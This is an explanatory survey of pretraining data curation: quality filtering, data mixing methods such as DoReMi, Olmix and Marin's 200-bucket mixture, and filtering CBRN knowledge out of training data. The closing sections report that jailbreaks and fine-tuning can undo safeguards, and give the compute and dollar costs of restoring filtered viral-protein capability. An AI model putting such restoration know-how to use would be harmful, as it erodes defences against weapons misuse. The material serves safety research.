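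Because 14 million tokens may be too few for a fair test of DCLM's filter, the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM tokens. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They then compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at several pool sizes. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the results from unfiltered text overtook those from filtered text after about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool, three epochs of a 2-billion-token pool and ten epochs of the 10-billion-token pool. A pool 15 times larger thus required about 150 times as much training. Larger models reached that point sooner. With 80 million parameters, unfiltered text gave better results at the smallest pool size but not at the largest. Past about 100 epochs the loss could start to rise again, so a model that needs that many may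 never do better on unfiltered text.

### Shuffled words, random letters and false statements

Mohri and colleagues added junk to the 670-million-token pool to find out how bad text could get before it did harm. In one test, they added other web pages with the words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool. The smallest model got worse with any amount. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the eightfold mixture, where it still had not caught up after 100 billion. Shuffled pages still contain some information because related words such as "France" and "Paris" remain on the same page.

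The other test used documents made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters, which carry no information about language. Small models again did worse, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

The researchers suggest that a large model can process bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep the two separate. They prove a version of this for a linear model of rank *r*, which can represent at most *r* independent patterns. If the data mixes several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, the lowest possible error is the unavoidable noise plus σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …. The σ values give the strength of the patterns from strongest to weakest, so the extra error comes from the patterns that don't fit. Once *r* is large enough for all of them, a junk task adds no error on the others. Language models aren't linear, so the proof makes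 the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

False statements in otherwise normal prose are a different problem, because nothing marks them as junk and a model can learn an error that many pages repeat. Mohri and colleagues work out when filtering can help. Suppose 100 passages answer a question, 90 of them correctly, and the model gives each answer in proportion to its frequency. A filter that keeps 80% of the correct passages and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 72 and 2, which raises the correct share from 90% to 97%. If only 50 passages were correct, the same filter would raise the share from 50% to 80%. A filter that keeps a smaller share of the correct passages than of the wrong ones makes the model worse, and a very strict filter may discard nearly all the correct passages.

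In a brief check, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. The researchers conclude that harmful errors are fairly rare, though they accept that a model trained on everything would probably learn some falsehoods. A check of four academic subjects is weak evidence about topics where online misinformation is common.

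### How far away the crossing point is

The researchers extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one calculation and four epochs in the other. In both, unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOP.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At six operations per parameter per token, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the corpus about 40 times, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The full corpus is also 24,000 times larger than the largest pool in the experiments. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much compute might be needed.

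No developer is close to 10³⁰ FLOP. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or roughly a thousandth of 10³⁰, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database from the research group Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts fine-tuning as well as pretraining in such totals. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest run would take nearly five more years to reach 10³⁰.

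Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the projected amount. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training, and a commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Compute for general English models is therefore still scarce relative to raw web text, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important as long as this is true.

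They also list other limits. They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas many current models use only a fraction of them. They did no post-training and gave no source extra weight. Their small random pools contained fewer duplicates than the whole web does, and their pages, all from before 2023, contained little machine-written text.

A developer with a small corpus may reach the crossing point much sooner. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on the 10-billion-token pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Some languages have far less good text than that pool. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that filtering one multilingual web corpus leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A strict filter could easily discard text that a model would have learned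 from in these languages, although Mohri and colleagues measured only English text.

### Rewriting weak documents

Developers can also rewrite a weak document while keeping its information. *RePro* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The developer scores the original web pages and keeps those above a threshold. If these don't provide enough tokens, a language model rephrases pages from the original pool. The developer scores the rephrased pages with the same measure, keeps the best, and trains on both selections. Because a rephrasing model can lose or invent facts, *RePro* uses reinforcement learning to train one that stays faithful to its source.

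*Recycling the Web* (2025) tested a method of this kind, called REWIRE, with models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mixing rewritten text with filtered web pages raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points respectively, compared with training on the filtered pages alone. The mixture also beat training with access to twice as much web data. About 82% of the added text came from documents that the filter would have discarded, so evidently many of those documents contained something worth learning.

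Unlike repetition, rewriting requires a language model to process every document, which takes compute. The rewritten documents may also score higher in the second round only because their style changed, as in the experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting. REWIRE's gains are more convincing than higher quality scores would be, because they were measured by testing trained models.

Mohri and colleagues consider how rewritten text might change their result, though they did not train on it. If weak pages help because they contain useful information, rewritten text would add to the supply of good tokens, and unfiltered data would need even more compute to catch up. If weak pages help mainly by keeping the model from memorising the good ones, rewritten text might be the better choice.

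## How much of each kind of data to use

After choosing which documents to keep or rewrite, a developer must still decide how often to train on each kind. Mixture weights are the shares of training tokens that come from each source or category. If a source contains *N* tokens and has a weight of *p* in a run of *R* tokens, the model trains on *pR* tokens from it, which is *pR*/*N* passes through the source. For example, a 50-billion-token source with a weight of 10% in a one-trillion-token run supplies 100 billion tokens, so the model trains on the whole source twice.

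Filtering can't replace weighting, because a filter treats all the documents it keeps alike and so can't make a model train on an encyclopedia twice. A filter is still needed to remove one bad page from a good source, since weights apply to whole groups. Xu and colleagues prove that neither filtering nor weighting is in general a special case of the other. Filters do, however, change the mixture. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages by topic and format, examines how selecting for quality implicitly changes the shares of each. For instance, FineWeb-Edu's educational filter increased the share of history and reduced the share of travel, although nobody had set a weight for either.

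### Weights set by hand or by a formula

The simplest approach is to choose weights by judgement, usually by raising the share of sources the developer trusts. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. Circumstances can matter as much as judgement. Marin's retrospective on its earlier 8-billion-parameter model describes phases the team had not planned. After 4.78 trillion tokens, the team found it had more time, so it switched to Nemotron-CC and computer code. At 11.1 trillion tokens, time was running short, and the team added several newer datasets for the final part of training.

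Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling, which gives small languages more than their natural share. If *qᵢ* is a language's share of the corpus, its weight is

*pᵢ* = *qᵢ*^(1/*T*) / (*q₁*^(1/*T*) + *q₂*^(1/*T*) + …)

At a temperature *T* of 1, the weights equal the languages' natural shares of the data. As *T* rises, the weights become more equal. Suppose a corpus has 990 billion tokens of English and 10 billion of Welsh, and the run takes one trillion tokens. At *T* = 1.43, Welsh rises from 1% to 3.9% of the run, or about four passes through the Welsh text. At *T* = 3.33, it rises to about 20%, or 201 billion tokens, which takes about 20 passes. By the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, those 201 billion tokens would help the model about as much as 118 billion tokens of new Welsh text.

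Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list temperatures of 1.43 for mBERT, 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5, and a staged increase from 1.43 to 3.33 for mmBERT. They point out that a single temperature rarely suits languages with very different amounts of data. An alternative, UniMax, spreads tokens evenly across languages but limits how many times any one language's data can be repeated.

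### Weights learned from small models

Other methods use small, cheap models to choose the weights for a large one. *DoReMi* (2023) raises the weight of domains where a small model still lags behind a reference:

1. The developer trains a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. The developer trains a second small model and regularly subtracts the reference model's loss from its loss in each domain. Negative gaps count as zero.
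3. After each comparison, the program multiplies every domain's weight by e^(*η* × gap), where *η* sets the size of the step, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The average of the weights over the second run becomes the mixture for the large model.

The reference model keeps the method from favouring text that is merely hard to predict. Suppose the second model has a loss of 4.0 on poetry and 1.5 on code, and the reference model has 3.9 and 1.0. Poetry has the higher loss, but the gap between the two models is 0.1 on poetry and 0.5 on code. With equal starting weights and *η* = 1, code's weight rises to 60%. *DoReMi* found its weights with a model of 280 million parameters and used them to train one with 8 billion. The method needs no test scores, but its result depends on how the developer divides the corpus into domains.

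RegMix chooses the weights by predicting how well different mixtures will perform. The developer trains many small models, each on a different random mixture, and tests them. The developer then fits a regression to predict the test results from the weights. A program searches for the weights with the best predicted result, which usually belong to a mixture that none of the small models was trained on. RegMix used 512 small models for 17 domains, and its regression consisted of decision trees.

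Data mixing laws replace the decision trees with a formula. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind the Olmo 3 mixture and use this version:

*Lᵢ* = *cᵢ* + e^(*aᵢ₁p₁* + *aᵢ₂p₂* + … + *aᵢₘpₘ*)

*Lᵢ* is the predicted loss on the correct answers to test *i*, and *p₁* to *pₘ* are the weights of the *m* domains. The constant *cᵢ* is the loss that remains whatever the mixture, and each *a* describes how one domain affects the test. A negative *a* means that more of that domain lowers the loss. In an invented example with only web text and code, a coding test has *c* = 0.4, *a* = 0.2 for web text and *a* = −1.6 for code. Raising the share of code from 10% to 30% lowers the predicted loss from 1.42 to 1.11. Raising it by another 20 percentage points, to 50%, lowers the loss by less, to 0.90, because adding code has diminishing returns.

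The formula has *m* + 1 unknown constants for each test, so the developer needs at least that many small runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend three times as many. With that many runs, the formula predicted results on new mixtures better than the other regression methods they compared, including decision trees. They then look for the mixture with the lowest average loss, while limiting how many times data can be repeated. If the limit is four passes, a 50-billion-token source can make up at most 20% of a one-trillion-token run.

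Datasets also change while a model is in development, and repeating all the small runs after every change takes a lot of compute. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore keep the ratios among unchanged domains fixed and recompute only the rest. Over five changes that ended with 64 domains, this kept 95% of the gain from recomputing everything, with 74% fewer runs.

### How Marin set 200 weights

Marin's latest large model shows how these steps fit together. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters and a planned training run of 18 trillion tokens. Held and colleagues built a pipeline called Datakit to prepare the data. It started with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets whose terms allow training. Most came from a few large producers, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, and the rest from many small collections. In Marin's dataset list from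 April 2026, the largest entry has 2.1 trillion tokens of medium-quality web pages and the smallest has 1.5 million tokens from the *Public Domain Review*.

Deduplication removed 12% of the documents but only 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8%, so the copies were shorter than average. In a caption to a diagram of the pipeline, Held writes that Datakit removes "most tokens" at this step. That contradicts the totals unless it means most of the tokens that Datakit removed overall. Decontamination, the other removal step, removed only 13.66 billion tokens, or 0.05%. About 23.1 trillion tokens remained.

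Datakit then sorted the documents by topic. A model turned each document into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content, and a program grouped documents with similar lists. The files that Marin (2026) released with the mixture define 5,000 small clusters, which the team merged into 40 topics. Another model gave each document a quality score, and the team divided the scores into five bands, which makes 200 buckets across the 40 topics. The team set the bands' limits separately for prose, code and mathematics, presumably because a single scale would rank some kinds of text too low.

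The lower-quality bands stayed in the corpus. Held thinks some low-quality documents are useful because much of what a model encounters in the world is messy. With 23.1 trillion tokens available for an 18-trillion-token run, sampling in proportion to size would have used about 78% of every bucket, so the weights determined which buckets the run would repeat and which it would mostly skip.

To choose the weights, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the 200 buckets and fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the weights. The rule from *Olmix* requires at least 603 runs for 200 buckets, so Marin was well above the minimum, but *Olmix* tested the rule on no more than 24 domains.

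Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the large model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. The team updated the mixture during training and later moved to a second phase with another mixture, so it used these fitted weights for only part of the run. Marin trained only one model of this size, so it can't compare it with an equally large model trained on another mixture.

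### Whether small runs predict large ones

Marin, RegMix and DoReMi all assume that a mixture that works well for small models will also work well for large ones. Xu and colleagues consider the evidence for this limited. Hall reports that Marin's small runs can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. This shows that the team can forecast how a given recipe will scale, but choosing a mixture is a different task, because it requires small models to rank different recipes correctly.

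Chen, Murray and colleagues tested whether data mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. They trained small models and models with 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was about 0.9 for small models with 15 million parameters or more, but 0.73 for models with 1 million. RegMix had recommended models with 1 million parameters, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found that its published code produces models with closer to 15 million.

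A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best of the resulting mixtures needed a third as many training steps to match the final performance of a model trained on data sampled from each source in proportion to its size.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They trained 96 reference models on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens each and compared their ranking with the ranking from shorter runs. The correlation was 0.53 when the short runs had 2 billion tokens and 0.82 when they had 12 billion. For the shortest runs, it was 0.85 on mathematics but only 0.12 on general tests such as common-sense questions. Part of the difference from *Olmix* may be due to the measure of success, because *Olmix* used the loss on correct answers, which changes smoothly, while Li, Zhao and colleagues used test scores. The general scores they list for different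 mixtures are close together, so chance could easily change the order.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also measured the correlation among only the best quarter of the reference models. It was 0.20 with 2-billion-token runs and 0.57 with 12-billion-token runs, so short runs seem better at ruling out bad mixtures than at finding the best one. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the mixture with the best predicted result was not the best for the larger model, and they got better results by moving the weights slightly back towards the natural shares. When predictions are imperfect, choosing the mixture with the best predicted result partly selects for errors that make a mixture look better than it is.

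Repetition causes part of the trouble. Suppose a developer tests the 50-billion-token source from the start of this section in a trial one-sixteenth as long as the full run. A weight of 10% amounts to 6.25 billion tokens, an eighth of the source, so the trial repeats none of it. The trial therefore can't measure the harm from repetition, and its results will tend to favor too high a weight for the scarce source. The developer can fix this by shrinking the source in the same proportion. If the trial uses only 3.125 billion tokens from the source, a weight of 10% means two passes, as in the full run.

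Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this remedy by mixing about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web pages. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share estimated from an ordinary trial at a sixteenth of the full length was off by 85 percentage points. Matching the repetition reduced the error to 10 points. Results with biomedical abstracts were similar, with errors of 70 and 15 points. But for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, matching the repetition raised the error from 25 to 55 points. Developers can also correct for repetition by running ordinary trials at two lengths and extrapolating. This reduced the error for the largest model to 9 points but used 19% of the full run's tokens. The trial models were all the same size as the final ones, so the experiment did not test whether developers can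 use smaller models for trials.

Li, Zhao and colleagues propose a way to test many mixtures with less compute. They trained seven models from the same starting point, each on a different dataset combined with general text. To imitate a mixture, they average the models' parameters, weighting each model by its dataset's share of the mixture, so testing a new mixture requires no further training. Seven models trained on 30 billion tokens each gave a correlation of 0.81, about as good as 112 separate trials of 12 billion tokens each, with less than a sixth of the compute.

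The evidence supports using small runs to choose a mixture, provided that the models aren't tiny and the developer accounts for repetition. However, the largest models in these comparisons had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and there is less evidence about larger ones. The K2 developers expected the blend that performed best in their small trials to do worst.

### How the choice of tests shapes the mixture

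A developer can't compare mixtures by training loss alone, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Dial mentions an earlier Marin model whose loss was lower partly because its mixture contained more code. The developer needs to compare mixtures on a fixed set of tests, and which tests they choose determines which mixture comes out best.

The invented example above shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer also uses a common-sense test, with *c* = 0.6, *a* = −0.9 for web text and *a* = 0 for code. The last two columns give the average loss with one common-sense test and with three identical ones.

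| Share of code | Loss, coding | Loss, common sense | Average, one of each | Average, one coding and three common-sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 26% | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.14 | **1.13** |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 66% | 0.77 | 1.34 | **1.05** | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.30 |

The best share of code falls from 66% to 26%, even though the data and the model are the same. Real test collections involve the same choice. Chen, Murray and colleagues average scores from 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense questions, and count each programming language as a separate test. Adding another programming language would therefore give code more influence over the mixture.

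When they allowed more repetition, the share of software development rose and the share of literature, which such tests don't reward, fell. They conclude that literature had received its larger share mainly because the more useful text was in short supply. A developer who wanted a model to write good fiction would need tests of fiction to find the right mixture. *CLIMB*, an Nvidia method that also searches for weights with small models, has been used in the same way to optimise a mixture for social sciences, which gave a 5% improvement over random sampling.

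Choosing the temperature for a multilingual model involves a similar judgement. In the earlier example, raising *T* from 1.43 to 3.33 gives Welsh about five times as many tokens, and the extra tokens all come from the English share. A regression can estimate how much English speakers would lose and Welsh speakers would gain, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give each.

The way test scores are combined can change which data mixture ranks best, even when the tests stay the same. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared a hand-set mixture with one that gave every dataset equal weight. The hand-set mixture scored 24.6% on code and 14.2% on mathematics, against 18.3% and 9.6% for equal weights, but it was slightly worse on general tests, at 58.1% against 59.0%. Its average score over the three areas was higher, at 32.3% against 29.0%. When the researchers instead ranked both mixtures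 against their 96 reference models, the equal mixture had the better average position, about 37th against 42nd. The reference models' general scores were so close together that a difference of less than one point moved the hand-set mixture from 9th place to 94th.

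## Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers leave out some text that a model would learn from, usually because it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of this text is well-written science, so a quality filter would keep it.

The more common safeguard is to let the model learn dangerous knowledge and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. But jailbreaks get past refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model (whose parameters are public) can train the refusals away. Researchers have also tried unlearning, further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences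 for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never acquired.

The argument for filtering has four premises:

1. A model can't use knowledge that it never learned.
2. Developers can find the text that teaches the dangerous knowledge.
3. Removing that text takes little useful knowledge with it.
4. The missing knowledge is hard to put back.

### What a filtered model doesn't know

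In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment on removing CBRN text from training data. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents, but a classifier had removed CBRN material from one model's data. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to CBRN weapons.

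Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing alone scores 25%. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little of this knowledge to lose. The filtered model was 5.8 points better. The 2.9-point drop is a third of 8.7, which is the 33% relative reduction that the researchers report. This calculation avoids counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Dividing by the whole score instead would give a reduction of 9%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the 33% is approximate.

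In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover background knowledge rather than how to make weapons. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, their preferred filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.0%, which halved the margin over guessing. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 26.8%, close to chance.

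Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in, because they could only afford models too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. One set of models trained without medical documents. Another set trained on all the documents, but with only the medical tokens filtered out. The researchers did this in two ways:

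- With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but the training software ignores its loss on them, so it never learns to predict them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it at all.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 when documents were filtered and more than 7,000 when tokens were removed. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large slowdown, and a slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. But other tests also showed that it knew very little. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as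 well as guessing. When a judging model graded answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models got about a tenth of the unfiltered model's score for correctness.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) extends the evidence to models of biology. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models that read chains of amino acids instead of words and predict the hidden ones. Such models help biologists design proteins, and their developers usually release the parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had studied filtering using Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants out of its training data. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison,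 so Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made every model worse at predicting them. It also made the larger models worse at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins, judged against laboratory measurements. The rank correlation fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear effect in smaller models. Most of the drop came from a single family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a filtered model performs on any other virus.

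In both studies, filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) for language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's skill with specialist text comes mostly from general language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model learns more about the field itself and so loses more when the specialist text is missing. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

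A model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without the summary. Filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A search tool supplies text in the same way, so filtering protects less when a model can search for the missing information.

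The researchers reply that anyone with such a tool could read the information without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the model can explain a paper that the user couldn't understand alone. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, did stop models from using the summaries. Filtering training data and circuit breaking can therefore complement each other, although no combination in the study held up when a model was both trained further and given text on the topic.

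### Finding the dangerous text

The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the training compute. The first stage searched the pretraining documents for about 6,000 terms that a large language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers, and it flagged 8.4% of the documents. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples, and the classifier cleared many of the documents.

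The classifier is deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what the classifier removes is harmless. With the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter removed 5.0% of midtraining documents, compared with 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

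Chen, Tucker and colleagues had no labelled documents to test classifiers on, so they had a model write harmful and harmless examples. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Scanning the whole corpus with Sonnet would have taken too much compute, so they used the small model. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered text, so a high F1 score is weak evidence that a filter will work. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial examples.

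In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering single tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering whole documents did and left the models better at biology. But few people have labelled text token by token, so the researchers generated the labels in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to drugs".
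2. They had another model pick out the medical features, about 600 in all.
3. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.
4. They trained a small, cheap classifier on the labels and ran it on the full corpus.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. To see how much its mistakes mattered, the researchers flipped some of its labels at random. Even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but this also removes more harmless text. Larger models can make up for some of this loss because they learn more from the harmless text that remains, but stricter filtering still made them worse overall in these tests.

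Even with better labels, a filter might not remove the right text, because a classifier finds text about a subject, which may not be the text that gives a model a capability. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers do not yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

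### What else the filter removes

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost little general ability. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the unfiltered model and the models trained with the preferred and strictest filters. The preferred filter used only keywords in pretraining and both filtering stages in midtraining. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

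| Test | No filter | Preferred filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, harder version | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

It is hard to see why removing biology papers would add seven points on LAMBADA, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the filters removed around 8% of the pretraining documents without much harm to performance. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. Their results for mathematics varied too much to show a clear effect.

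Removing a subject from the training data weakens a model more on closely related subjects than on distant ones. For *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the rest. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.27 higher than an unfiltered model's for medical questions, 0.44 higher for biology and 0.03 higher for general subjects. By contrast, leaving out viral proteins hardly changed the protein models' predictions for other proteins.

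These results depend on what the researchers count as useful. To measure knowledge of harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out its questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the WMDP topics. Their measure therefore misses any loss of virology knowledge, which would matter to a doctor or vaccine researcher.

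A filter might also take away a model's ability to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

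The researchers think the model with tokens removed only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That approach wouldn't work for toxic language, because the same words also appear in harmless text. It also has limits within medicine, since the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore find it hard to make such a model refuse one missing subject but discuss another.

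### How long the ignorance lasts

Researchers test durability by training a filtered model on the kind of text that was removed and measuring how much training it needs to match an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, applied to an unfiltered model, failed after a small fraction of that training. It failed even after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

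Maiwald and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. Their protein models regained almost all the capability that filtering had removed, and the most expensive to restore, with 3 billion parameters, took between 47 and 79 dollars of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

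Other studies compare filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity on a chosen subject. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens their largest models needed to catch up. Compared with the RMU model, the one trained without medical documents needed about 1.5 times as many, and the one trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as many. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The model caught up after 85 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million for RMU.

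The model that Glarou and Jaggi trained without medical documents caught up after only 0.1 million tokens. They delayed this by also training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to raise the loss on medical documents instead of lowering it. The model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many, but still only 0.01% of the tokens in its pretraining.

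During midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology documents written by a model. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right.

### Why the durability results differ

The table shows how much further training each filtered model received. The figure for the protein model is a conversion from compute to tokens.

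| Study | Parameters | Measure | Further training | Caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 million tokens | Yes |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Answers to biology questions | 305 million tokens | No |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | Yes |

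Part of the disagreement is about what counts as durable. The further training in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOP (13 × 10¹⁸ operations), at six operations per parameter per token. The largest protein model took 14 to 24 exaFLOP to catch up. These amounts are similar, but O'Brien and colleagues compare theirs with what it takes to defeat other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues convert theirs to dollars.

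Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about 50 dollars, and they treat this as the cost of undoing the filter. But the model still scored below the unfiltered one at the end of the run, so the 50 dollars did not cover a full recovery. O'Brien and colleagues concede, however, that 10,000 steps is not much training and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run more.

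How quickly a filtered model seems to catch up also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical research papers, but even their unfiltered model had trained only on web pages. A little training on research papers teaches a filtered model their style and format, which the unfiltered model had less chance to learn. The filtered model may therefore reach the same loss with less medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles after training on other Wikipedia articles, so there was no new format to learn. Their model needed more than half as many biology tokens as the filter had removed to catch up. Answering questions correctly probably takes even more knowledge, which may help explain why the *Deep Ignorance* models did not catch up.

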